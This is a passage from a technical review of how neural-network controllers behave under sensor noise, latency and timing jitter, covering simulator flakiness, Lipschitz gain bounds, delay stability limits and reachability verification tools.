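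Discarding flaky tests as simulator errors would be a mistake. Two of the researchers watched reruns of 40 flaky tests and saw a physically impossible run in only one test, where the streets disappeared. In many of the others, small differences in plausible driving decided the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a car narrowly missed a bicycle in one run and hit it in another.

Running each test once can also miss failures. With one run per test of Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 19 cases in which the car came too close to another vehicle. When they kept the worst of ten runs for each test, they found 66. In a fully repeatable simulation, all ten runs of a test would have given the same result.

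The measured variation also depends on the simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, but none were in MetaDrive. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running at the same time as possible causes. It also describes an elevator-assignment system that was not repeatable even though its simulator was, because the system used a search algorithm with random steps.

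Two replay tests can show whether the variation comes from the controller or the simulator. If the controller receives the same recorded readings twice and its actions differ, the controller varies. If the simulator receives the same recorded actions at the same simulated times and the paths differ, the simulator varies. If each is repeatable alone but the two are not repeatable together, the likely cause is the timing of their exchange, for example because the simulated car keeps moving while the network computes. Making the simulator wait for each action removes this timing variation, but it also removes the effect of latency, which the engineer must then add back as a known delay.

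When the simulator can't be made repeatable, undisturbed pairs of runs provide a baseline. Suppose the outcome differs in 6% of 1,000 undisturbed pairs and in 9% of 1,000 pairs with one late reading. Only the extra 3 percentage points, rather than the full 9, can be due to the late reading, and their standard error is about 1.2 points.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and searching for failures on which they agree, since these are more likely to be reliable. This is a sensible way to find robust failures, but it may miss the scenarios a sensitivity test is meant to find, in which a tiny difference decides the outcome.

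### How many trials are enough

Suppose each trial has a probability p of producing a changed decision. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no changed decisions in 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%. If there had been one, the limit would be about 0.16%. For a controller that makes 50 decisions a second, even a rate of 0.1% means one changed decision every 20 seconds. To support a claim of fewer than one changed decision an hour, the engineer would need about 540,000 trials without a change.

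The trials must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive steps cover only one minute of driving, and the margin usually changes little from one step to the next, so they may amount to only a few independent trials. It is safer to take widely separated moments from many runs, or to count each run as one trial.

The limit applies only to the conditions that the engineer sampled. For example, three thousand trials on dry roads don't support a claim about rain, and neither do tests with 2 milliseconds of jitter support a claim about 20 milliseconds. If one condition matters more than the others, it needs its own trials.

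Tests on real machines usually have far fewer trials. Ten successes in ten attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Small samples are more informative when every condition is tested from the same starts. Suppose a robot succeeds from 180 of 200 starts without added delay and from 170 with it. Two unrelated sets of 200 runs could easily differ by that much by chance. But if the starts are matched and 12 change from success to failure while only 2 change the other way, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1.3% of the time.

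### Searching for the worst case

Random tests estimate how often something happens under the sampled conditions, but they are poor at finding a rare sequence of errors that all push the machine in the same direction. If a crash requires 12 readings in a row to err the same way, and each has an even chance of doing so, only about one run in 4,100 will contain the sequence. A deliberate attack in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) found a weakness in a control loop that extensive random simulation had missed. Evans and Armellin (2026) also point out in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* that random simulation leaves every state between the samples untested.

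In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish and colleagues developed a method that finds the least sensor noise that can drive a controller into a safety violation. It works for controllers that choose from a list of actions. Each possible action from a given state leads to a new state, so all possible futures form a tree. At each state, the network would choose one of the actions without any noise. For each of the others, a verification program finds the smallest error in the sensor reading that would make the network choose it.

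The method measures noise as a share of each sensor's range, and a path's noise is the largest error it needs at any one step. A path that needs errors of 0.3% and then 0.9% counts as 0.9%, while one that needs 0.4% at every step counts as 0.4%. The search continues from the unexplored branch with the smallest error, so when it first reaches a violation, it has already shown that every path needing less noise is safe. If the engineer stops the search early, the noise level reached so far is still a proven safe limit for that starting point and run length.

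The search can also run backwards from a collision until it reaches a safe state. The researchers did this for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, because there are far fewer collision states than starting states.

| Task | Violation | Least noise found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft come within 500 feet | 0.6% |
| Formation flight | Wingman comes within 150 feet of the lead aircraft | 7.2% |
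| Cart and pole | Pole tips more than 12 degrees or cart goes too far | 1.6% |
| Lunar lander | Craft lands outside the pad or drifts too far | 0.1% |

The required noise was below 1% in only two of the four tasks, although the paper describes it as generally below 1%. For ACAS Xu, 0.6% noise means an error of 385 feet in the distance and about 2.3 degrees in the angles. When only one measurement was noisy, the controller was most sensitive to errors in the bearing to the other aircraft, and an error of 5 degrees was enough to cause a collision.

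These errors had to persist to cause a violation. Most of the unsafe ACAS Xu and formation flights required some noise at more than 75% of the steps, and no violation in any task resulted from a single noisy reading. One late reading is therefore unlikely to cause a violation, but a constant delay produces errors at every step. An aircraft flying at 800 feet per second, the speed in the ACAS Xu tests, covers 385 feet in about half a second. The error from a delay might not be in the worst direction, so this comparison doesn't show that a half-second delay would cause a collision.

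On the cart and pole, the researchers compared their result with three existing attack methods. The best first succeeded at 1.65% noise, close to the minimum of 1.6%, while the other two needed more than 13%. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a better attack may succeed with much less noise.

The guarantee applies to one start at a time. To cover many starts, Krish and colleagues used an optimisation method that picks promising ones but can miss the worst. The tree also grows quickly with the number of actions and steps, so they limited the cart-and-pole runs to 15 steps. The results may not carry over to controllers with continuous commands. When they applied the noisy readings from the formation task to a continuous version of the controller, the aircraft came closer together but never collided.

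### What safety authorities ask for

Aviation authorities already expect developers to examine worst-case execution time, which the avionics software standard DO-178C includes in the review of the program code. Output stability is harder to specify for a trained network, because no line of code sets how much the output may change when a sensor reading changes slightly.

Issue 02 of the Concept Paper on machine learning from EASA, the European aviation regulator, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It asks applicants to verify that both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft remain stable under small input fluctuations. It sets no universal limit on the change in output, so the applicant has to justify one for the intended use. The test sequence above could supply evidence, but the applicant would also have to show that the tests cover the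 conditions in which the system will operate.

The guidance is still changing. EASA accepted comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026, and its paper for a September conference still called the issue proposed (EASA, 2026). The agency has also drafted detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly responsible for ARP6983/ED-324, which concerns the process of developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning.

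For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. This specification adds guidance on AI to the existing vehicle safety standards, but manufacturers must work out suitable limits for their own systems. For medical devices, Swami notes that a software standard and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration already call for timing checks under foreseeable conditions of use, but that certification tests typically don't measure a network's latency under a realistic workload.

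## Can a limit on the change in action be computed from the weights?

Software can compute a limit on the gain of most networks from their weights. Unlike test results, this limit also covers inputs nobody has tried. If the gain is at most L, an input error of size δ changes the action by at most Lδ. The computed limit is often well above the true gain.

### From a gain to a guarantee

Two rectified linear units are enough to implement the lane-keeping rule u = −(3e + 4v):

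$$w_1 = \max(0,\,3e+4v), \qquad w_2 = \max(0,\,-3e-4v), \qquad u = -w_1 + w_2.$$

Only w₁ is on when 3e + 4v is positive, and only w₂ is on when it is negative. The true gain is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

The reading that came 10 milliseconds late changed e by 0.005 and v by 0.1, an error of size 0.1001. For an error of that size, the gain limits the change in the command to 0.50, and the command changed by 0.415. The limit is higher because it must hold for an error of this size in the worst direction, and this error was almost entirely in v.

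The limit also depends on the units. With the offset in centimetres, the same rule has weights of 0.03 and 4 and a gain of about 4. But the same late reading now counts as an error of 0.51, so the limit rises to 2.04. Engineers usually rescale the inputs to comparable ranges before computing a gain.

For a choice from a list, let L be the gain of the whole list of scores. An input error δ then moves the scores by a total distance of at most Lδ. The most harmful way to use that distance is to lower the leading score and raise a rival by Lδ/√2 each, which reduces the margin m by √2·Lδ. The choice can't change if

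$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) prove this condition in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. If "climb" scores 1.0, "descend" scores 0.8 and L is 5, no error below 0.028 can change the choice. The earlier condition, m/(2L), limited the gain of each score separately, so it allowed both scores to move by the full Lδ at once.

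The same reasoning converts a gain into a limit on how late a reading can safely be. The lane-keeping command of −2.6 is 0.2 short of the magnitude that triggers the emergency rule, 2.8, and each millisecond of lateness adds about 0.01 to the input error. With a gain of 5, the rule cannot trigger for readings up to 4.0 milliseconds late. It actually triggers at 4.8 milliseconds.

### Why the exact gain is hard to compute

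In a network of rectified linear units, each pattern of on and off units gives a linear formula, and the gain of each formula is easy to compute. The network's exact gain is the largest of these among the patterns that some input can produce. But 50 units have about 10¹⁵ patterns, and the software must also check which of them can occur. Computing the exact gain is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, so no known method is fast for every network. Practical methods compute an upper limit instead.

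The simplest limit is the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. In the lane-keeping network, an error of size 1 can change both sums by 5 in opposite directions, so the first layer's norm is √(25 + 25) = 7.07. The output layer's norm is √2, and the units between the two layers never enlarge a difference. The limit is therefore 7.07 × √2 = 10, which is twice the true gain.

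For the late reading, this gives a limit of 1.00 instead of 0.50, and the guaranteed tolerance falls from 4.0 milliseconds to 2.0. The limit is too high because the output layer amplifies a difference by its maximum factor only if w₁ and w₂ both change, and in this network one of them is always zero. Such errors can multiply in deep networks. If the limit for each of ten successive blocks of layers is too large by a factor of two, the limit for the whole network is too large by a factor of 1,024. A high computed limit therefore does not prove that a network is sensitive.

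### Treating all the layers together

LipSDP, the method that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced, analyses all the layers at once. It relies on the fact that common units have a slope between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δw between 0 and Δz, so Δw(Δz − Δw) is never negative. The software looks for the smallest L, and a non-negative multiplier λ for each unit, such that

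$$|\Delta u|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta w_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta w_i) \;\le\; L^2\,|\Delta x|^2$$

for every possible change in the input x and in the units' outputs. In the real network the added terms are never negative, so |Δu| can't exceed L|Δx|. Finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite program, a standard kind of optimisation over matrices.

For the lane-keeping network, the best multipliers are both 2 and the limit is again 10. LipSDP ignores the biases, the constants that a network adds to each unit's input, so its limit must hold whatever the biases are. If both units had a bias of 1, both would be on near the lane centre, the output would be −2(3e + 4v), and the gain there would actually be 10, so LipSDP cannot give a lower limit.

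For trained image classifiers with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues obtained lower limits with LipSDP than with two earlier methods. With one multiplier per unit, the calculation took 5 seconds for a single layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000. They handled a network with 50,000 units in 12 minutes by splitting it into blocks of five layers and multiplying the blocks' limits, which makes the result somewhat less accurate. Xue and colleagues later split the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, so no accuracy was lost. However, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that methods of this kind still scale much worse than multiplying norms.

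One version of LipSDP can give a limit below the true gain, as *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) shows with a counterexample. In this version, Fazlyab and colleagues added constraints between pairs of units to get lower limits, reasoning that all units apply the same function. But suppose the inputs to two rectified linear units both rise by 1, one from −1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. Their outputs change by 0 and 1, while the pair constraint would require equal changes. The versions with one multiplier per unit or per layer remain valid. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still presents the method using the original lemma, so an engineer who uses LipSDP should check which constraints the software includes.

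### Limits for a range of inputs

A local limit covers only the inputs near a given reading, so the software can often determine which units are on. For the reading e = 0.20 and v = 0.5, with errors of up to 0.1 in each, 3e + 4v lies between 1.9 and 3.3, so w₁ is always on and w₂ is always off. The local gain is exactly 5, and the command stays between −3.3 and −1.9. Near the lane centre, 3e + 4v can have either sign, so the software can't use interval arithmetic to determine which unit is on, and the gain limit returns to 10.

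The gain also depends on the size of the range. In the version of the network with an extra unit, if errors in v are at most 0.04, the input stays below the bend at v = 0.55 and the gain is 5. With errors of up to 0.1, the input can cross the bend, and the gain rises to √(3² + 24²), about 24.

Interval bounds can be wider than necessary because they ignore that several units depend on the same input. Suppose a network subtracts max(0, 3e + 4v − 1) from max(0, 3e + 4v). In the range above, both units are on and the difference is always 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each unit, 0.9 to 2.3 for the first and 1.9 to 3.3 for the second, so it bounds the difference between −0.4 and 2.4. Linear relaxation carries each unit's formula forward, so 3e + 4v cancels and the result is exactly 1.

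When a unit's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number h, linear relaxation encloses the bend between straight lines:

$$\max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{h\,(z-l)}{h-l}, \qquad \max(0,z)\ge 0, \qquad \max(0,z)\ge z.$$

The upper line is furthest from the true function at z = 0, where the gap is 0.5 if z ranges from −1 to 1 but only 0.05 if it ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. The calculation is fast, but these gaps add up from layer to layer, so it works best for small input ranges and networks that are not too deep.

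Semidefinite programming can also give local limits. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) combines it with a test that can confirm a limit is exact. Sampling the slope at many points takes less computation, but Fazlyab and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee an upper limit, since the steepest point may lie between the samples.

| Method | Inputs covered | Limit for the lane-keeping network (true gain 5) | Computing effort |
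|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | All | 10 | Very low, even for large networks |
| LipSDP | All | 10 | Minutes for a few thousand units |
| Intervals or linear relaxation | A chosen range | 5 near the example reading | Low, but repeated for each range |
| Network built to a chosen gain | All | Chosen before training | Extra work during training |

### Copying an expert under a gain limit

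Instead of computing the gain after training, engineers can restrict it from the start. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this for behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a network copies recorded actions. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, they divide each layer's weights by the layer's norm and multiply them by a trainable number c:

$$\hat W_i = c_i\,\frac{W_i}{\|W_i\|_\infty}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda \max\!\Big(\prod_i c_i - L,\; 0\Big).$$

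The norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which suits cases where error is measured as the largest error in any single input. For one action, the product of the c's is a proven limit on the gain. The penalty discourages a product above the target L but doesn't prevent one, so the engineer needs to calculate the actual limit from the trained network.

The researchers recorded 100 runs of an expert controller in each of four simulated tasks, then trained networks to copy it. During testing, they disturbed the networks' readings at every step, using random noise and two kinds of trained attack. The table shows the average rewards without noise and under the most harmful disturbance.

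| Task | Target gain | Largest error | Ordinary network: no noise → worst | Limited network: no noise → worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 0.03 | 3340 → 889 | 3330 → 1094 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 0.03 | 4378 → 1394 | 4370 → 2268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 0.03 | 5399 → 2348 | 5313 → 3548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 0.10 | 483 → 186 | 473 → 207 |

Without noise, the limit lowered the reward by at most about 2%. Under the worst disturbance, it raised the reward by 63% on Walker2D and 51% on Humanoid, but by 23% on Hopper and 11% on CartPole. The results varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 500 for both Hopper networks. A stronger attack might have done more harm. The network behaved like an ordinary one when the researchers set the target gain too high, and it performed worse without noise when they set it too low.

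These improvements are measurements, and the proven guarantees behind them are weak. An action in Hopper lies between −1 and 1, so a gain of 50 and an error of 0.03 allow it to change by 1.5, three quarters of its range. Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on the lost reward. For a controller that picks actions at random with learned probabilities, as in CartPole, the loss is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,L_\pi\,\varepsilon,$$

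where R_max is the largest reward per step, γ the discount factor, L_π the gain of the probabilities and ε the largest error. The total discounted reward can't exceed R_max/(1 − γ) in any case, so this is informative only if L_π·ε is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that means below 0.01. In the CartPole test, the target gain and the error alone give a product of 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are loose, and that a policy with a high one may still be robust.

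### Removing weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) show in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* that pruning a trained network never raises the gain limit they calculate by multiplying together a norm for each layer. Each norm depends only on the absolute sizes of the weights, so setting a weight to zero can't increase it.

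The title claims more than the theorem, which is about the computed limit rather than the true gain. A network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always returns 0, so its gain is 0, but removing one of its two output weights raises the gain to 1. Removing a weight can also lower the limit while making the controller worse. In the lane-keeping network, removing the output weight of w₂ lowers the limit from 10 to 7.1, but the true gain stays at 5 and the car no longer corrects its steering when 3e + 4v is negative.

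The researchers pruned networks during training for three simulated robots and compared them with unpruned networks trained to resist disturbed readings. Removing 30 to 50% of the weights for Hopper and Walker2d, and 50 to 70% for HalfCheetah, gave the best compromise between reward with and without attacks. At these levels, the pruned networks earned 1.1 to 1.6 times as much reward under attack as the unpruned networks. Beyond 50%, Walker2d's robustness collapsed. The researchers identified the best levels from these same results, which tends to make the gains look larger. Training can enlarge the remaining weights, so the theorem does not guarantee that a network pruned during training ends with a lower limit.

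### Adding memory

For a recurrent network, the limit must also cover the later actions that a wrong reading affects through the hidden state. The corresponding measure is the incremental gain, which compares two whole sequences of readings, y and y′, that start from the same hidden state:

$$\sqrt{\sum_k |a_k - a'_k|^2} \;\le\; \gamma\,\sqrt{\sum_k |y_k - y'_k|^2}.$$

Here γ is the gain, not a discount factor. If γ is 10 and a single reading is off by 0.1, the squared changes in all later actions add up to at most 1, so no action can change by more than 1, however much later it comes.

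*Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025) explains that a limit on the ordinary gain, which compares the size of the output with the size of the input, does not limit how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. For example, a rule that returns y when y is below 1 and −y otherwise never produces an output larger in magnitude than its input, but two inputs just below and just above 1 give outputs that differ by about 2.

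The incremental gain doesn't show how quickly a disturbance fades, which is a matter of contraction. A network is contracting if two runs with the same readings but different initial hidden states satisfy

$$|h_k - h'_k| \le K\alpha^k\,|h_0 - h'_0|, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

The constant K allows the difference to grow at first. A memory with the update h′ = 0.5h + 0.4 max(0, h) + y is contracting, because each step multiplies any difference by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9.

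Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) designed a class of networks, *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (RENs), that are contracting whatever values training gives them. In the notation used here, leaving out the constant terms, a REN computes

$$\begin{aligned} w_k &= \sigma(C_1 h_{k-1} + D_{11} w_k + D_{12}\, y_k),\\ h_k &= A h_{k-1} + B_1 w_k + B_2\, y_k,\\ a_k &= C_2 h_{k-1} + D_{21} w_k + D_{22}\, y_k. \end{aligned}$$

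The units' outputs w appear on both sides of the first line, so the computer has to solve for them at every step. In a simpler version, each unit depends only on units before it, and the computer can compute the outputs in order.

The proof uses the same fact about slopes as LipSDP. It requires a matrix P such that the weighted distance Δhᵀ P Δh shrinks at every step, whatever the readings are. Revay and colleagues construct the network's weights so that this condition always holds, because checking it after each training update would be slow. They train an unrestricted matrix X, compute XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, which is positive definite for any X, and build the weights from the blocks of the resulting matrix. For a memory with a single number, a similar method would be to train an unrestricted number x and use a = tanh x, which always lies between −1 and 1. A related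 construction keeps the incremental gain below a chosen limit.

The researchers tested RENs on measurements from an F-16 fighter on the ground, with a shaker on one wing. The networks had to predict the vibration at three points of the aircraft from the shaking force. The table shows the simpler version. The observed gain comes from a search for the most harmful pairs of inputs, so the true gain lies between the observed and the guaranteed value.

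| Guaranteed limit | Largest gain observed | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None chosen | 91.0 | 16.2% |

At low limits, the guarantee is close to the true gain, unlike many limits computed after training. But lowering the limit from 100 to 10 nearly doubled the prediction error. Two ordinary recurrent networks of similar size had observed gains of 290 and 980. The REN without a chosen limit, which was constrained only to be contracting, predicted slightly better than either. The networks predicted the aircraft's vibration but did not control the aircraft.

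Later work reduces the computation such networks need. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) replace the equation the computer has to solve with an ordinary feedforward network whose gain is at most 1. Their design, *R2DN*, trains and runs up to ten times faster with similar accuracy. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) shortens the hidden state of a REN while keeping its guarantees. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) applies similar slope constraints to control, including when units can have negative slopes.

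### When a low gain is the wrong goal

Some tasks need a high gain. If a car has to go from no braking to 6 metres per second squared as the measured distance to an obstacle shrinks by half a metre, its controller needs a gain of at least 12. With a limit of 5, the same change would take 1.2 metres. Kwak and Hwang (2026) argue more generally in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* that one limit can't suit every region of the inputs, so it may exclude the best controller. They instead use penalties that encourage smooth actions but don't prove a limit.

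A low gain can even make failure certain. An inverted pendulum one metre long accelerates away from upright at 9.8 radians per second squared for each radian of lean. If a controller has no memory, commands zero when the pendulum is upright, and has a gain below 9.8, it can't right a pendulum that starts out leaning and at rest.

A controller with finite gain also cannot jump from one numerical command to another. If it steers left on one side of the traffic island's midline and right on the other, it must command every angle in between at some position, including straight ahead. Lowering the gain widens the strip of positions from which the car heads almost directly for the island.

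A low gain on each call also doesn't prevent two runs from drifting apart, as in the traffic-island example. Revay and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a contracting network guarantees a stable loop. A conventional controller stabilises the machine and uses a model to predict each reading. The network receives only the prediction error, and its output is added to the conventional command. Since the model accounts for the effects of the combined command, the network's actions don't change its own later inputs, so the loop can't amplify differences through the network.

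In a simulated example, the network learned to counter small disturbances strongly and large ones more gently, which kept its commands within their limits. A linear controller had to respond in proportion to every disturbance, so keeping its commands within the limits for large disturbances made it too weak against small ones. The stability guarantee holds only if the machine is linear and the model of it is exact.

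## Can the whole control loop be proved safe when its timing varies?

A gain limit covers a single call of the network. To prove that a machine stays safe, an engineer must also account for how the machine moves and how late each action may be. For one simple loop, the proof takes a short calculation.

### A delay limit worked out by hand

Suppose a drone corrects its height by climbing or descending at a speed proportional to the measured error. With x for the height error, k for the gain and τ for the age of the reading in use,

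$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau).$$

Without delay, the error decays. With a long constant delay, the drone overshoots and swings up and down. At the limit of stability the swings keep the same size, so x = cos ωt must solve the equation. The shortest delay that allows this is τ = π/(2k), with ω = k. The swings die out if the delay is shorter and grow if it is longer. For k = 5 per second, the limit is 314 milliseconds.

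If the delay can vary between 0 and a maximum of q seconds, the limit is lower. In the most harmful pattern, the drone starts at rest, 1 metre too high. The software uses that first reading for q seconds, so the drone descends at speed k to a height error of 1 − kq. The software then uses readings that are q seconds old. These fall from 1 to 0 over the next 1/k seconds, while the drone descends another half metre. It comes to rest kq − 1/2 metres below its target, and the pattern can repeat in the other direction. The swings grow if kq is above 3/2.

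No other pattern does more harm. After the drone passes its target, it moves further away only while it uses readings from before the crossing, so for at most q seconds. If M was the largest recent error, the drone never moved faster than kM. A reading taken s seconds before the crossing therefore showed an error of at most kMs, and at most M. Adding up the resulting speeds over those q seconds gives a new error of at most (kq − 1/2)M when kq is at least 1, and at most M/2 otherwise. Every pattern is therefore safe if kq is below 3/2, a classical limit associated with Myshkis and Yorke. For k = 5, the limit on q is 300 milliseconds.

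At a constant delay of 310 milliseconds, the swings die out. When the delay follows the harmful pattern, with a maximum of 310 milliseconds and an average of only 216, each swing is 5% larger than the last. Here too, tests at constant delays would miss the instability.

Some timing patterns are less harmful. If the software takes a fresh reading every T seconds and applies the command at once, the reading's age rises from 0 to T, then drops back to 0 with each new reading. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − kT, so the error dies out for any T below 400 milliseconds. An engineer who knows the timing pattern can therefore allow longer delays than one who knows only the maximum delay.

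### Following all possible runs at once

Most machines are too complicated for such a calculation, so engineers use software to enclose the reachable set. It first encloses all possible starting states in a simple shape, such as a box. It bounds the network's outputs over that shape, using methods like those for a single call. It then advances the machine's equations by one period for every combination of state and action within the bounds, and encloses the result in a new shape.

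The software repeats these steps until the end of the run. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, no run from those starting states can reach one in that time. If an enclosure does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure may include states that the machine can't reach.

The drone shows how quickly enclosures can grow. With k = 5, a period of 100 milliseconds and no latency, every real run halves its error at each step. If the error starts between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, it lies between 0.45 and 0.55 metres after one step. A simple box method tracks only the range of the error and the range of the commanded speed, which is −5.5 to −4.5 metres per second. It must therefore allow the largest error to occur with the weakest correction, and it returns a range from 0.35 to 0.65 metres. This is 1.5 times as wide as the starting range, although the true range has halved in width.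 After one second the box is 11.5 metres wide and the true range about 0.2 millimetres.

Better tools write the state and the command as formulas in the same variables, which preserves the link between a large error and a strong correction. For the drone, this gives the exact answer. With a curved network or a nonlinear machine, the formulas are only approximate and lose some of that link. Boxes also include states the system can't reach whenever the true set is tilted or curved, and the next step carries those extra states forward, which is called the wrapping effect.

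Uncertain timing enlarges the enclosures further. If a reading may come up to 10 milliseconds early or late, the software must include every value the sensor could return in that 20-millisecond window. A drone moving at 5 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in that time, which widens the range of possible commands by 0.5 metres per second and the next enclosure by 5 centimetres.

*Worst-Case Analysis of Digital Control Loops with Uncertain Input/Output Timing* (Gaukler and Ulbrich, 2019) proposed this problem as a benchmark for verification tools. In its model, each sensor and actuator has its own time window in every period. With three sensors and three actuators whose windows overlap, the six events can happen in 720 orders. Reachability tools typically add some error at every event. They work best when events are few and the machine is stable between them, but a digital control loop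 often has many events and a machine that is unstable between them.

The examples ranged from a system with one state variable to a simplified quadcopter, and none included a neural network. The tools proved stability only for the most trivial examples. On the others, the tools stopped with an error or ran out of time.

### What current tools can verify

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition tests tools on complete control loops with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. The table shows some results from CORA, a tool developed at the Technical University of Munich.

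| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Control period | Length of run | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 0.1 s | 5 s | Verified in 3 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 0.2 s | 10 s | Verified in 8 s |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 3 of 64 | 0.1 s | 5 s | Verified in 33 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 0.2 s | 6 s | Verified in 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 0.2 s | 6 s | Verified in 2 s |
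| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 1 s | 40 s | Undecided after 95 s |

With their variants, the 12 benchmarks make up 23 cases. CORA verified 14 of them, found a violation in 7 and left 2 undecided. For one of the 14, a pole balanced on a cart, it succeeded only after each range of starting values was cut to 40% of its specified width. Because the system has four state variables, this left less than 3% of the original set. In the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosures grew uncontrollably.

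These networks are small. The docking network has about 67,000 weights, compared with 3 billion in the robot model that Black and colleagues cite. CORA also reached the same 23 verdicts in the previous year's competition, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025).

None of the 12 benchmarks allows jitter. The loops sample the network's input at fixed times, and only the cart-and-pole task specifies a latency, a constant 20 milliseconds. Timing assumptions can affect the verification result. The tool immrax can't represent sampling, so it treats the network as if it acted continuously. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this made its results differ from those of the other tools on two benchmarks, a pendulum and the control of a rotating body.

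### Why faster controllers were harder to verify

A controller that acts more often usually controls better, but verification tools then have to analyse more steps per second of motion. For the drone, the simple box method widens the range by a factor of 32 over one second at 5 commands a second, 58 at 10, and 131 at 100.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway at 5 metres per second. Nobody can list every image the camera might take, so they replaced the camera with a network that generates images of 8 by 16 pixels from the aircraft's offset, its heading and two numbers that represent other variations. They divided the possible offsets and headings into 128 × 128 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each cell in one time step. A cell counts as verified if no sequence of these steps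 starting from it leads off the runway, however long the aircraft taxis.

| Control rate | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous, new method | 84% |

The analysis adds some error at every step, so its results can get worse at 100 commands a second even though the aircraft doesn't become more dangerous. If a 20-metre-wide runway is divided into 128 strips, each strip is about 16 centimetres wide. At a heading of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves less than 1 centimetre sideways in a hundredth of a second. But if any part of the computed set touches the next strip, the analysis must count that whole strip as reachable, and the next step starts from the enlarged set.

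The new method treats the controller as if it acted continuously, so the number of steps no longer depends on the control rate. For each cell, the researchers simulated random runs to find the region the aircraft might cross in one time step, then enlarged it for safety. Because standard reachability tools can't handle a network that acts continuously, they replaced the network with a linear formula fitted to its commands in that region, plus a margin for the largest difference they found between the two. If the set computed by the tool extended outside the region, they enlarged the region and started again.

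To complete this proof, someone still has to show that the network's commands stay within the margin. The researchers tried two verification programs, but for about 80% of the cells, neither could determine whether they do. Most of the other cells passed, and a few exceeded the margin by about 5%. Increasing all margins by 10% lowered the verified share slightly, to 83%, but most cells still lacked a proof that the commands stay within the margin.

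A result that assumes the controller acts continuously doesn't cover irregular timing either. The drone is stable at any gain if it acts continuously and without delay, but sampling every half second makes it unstable at k = 5. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that real control rates fluctuate slightly, and they leave variable rates to future work.

### Working backwards from a failure

Another method avoids the swelling shapes by starting from the failures. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assign each state x a value V(x, t), which is the closest the machine will come to a failure between time t and the end of the run if every measurement error is as harmful as possible. Let l(x) be the distance to failure now, f the machine's equations, π the controller and e the error in the estimated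 state. Over a short time Δt, the values follow

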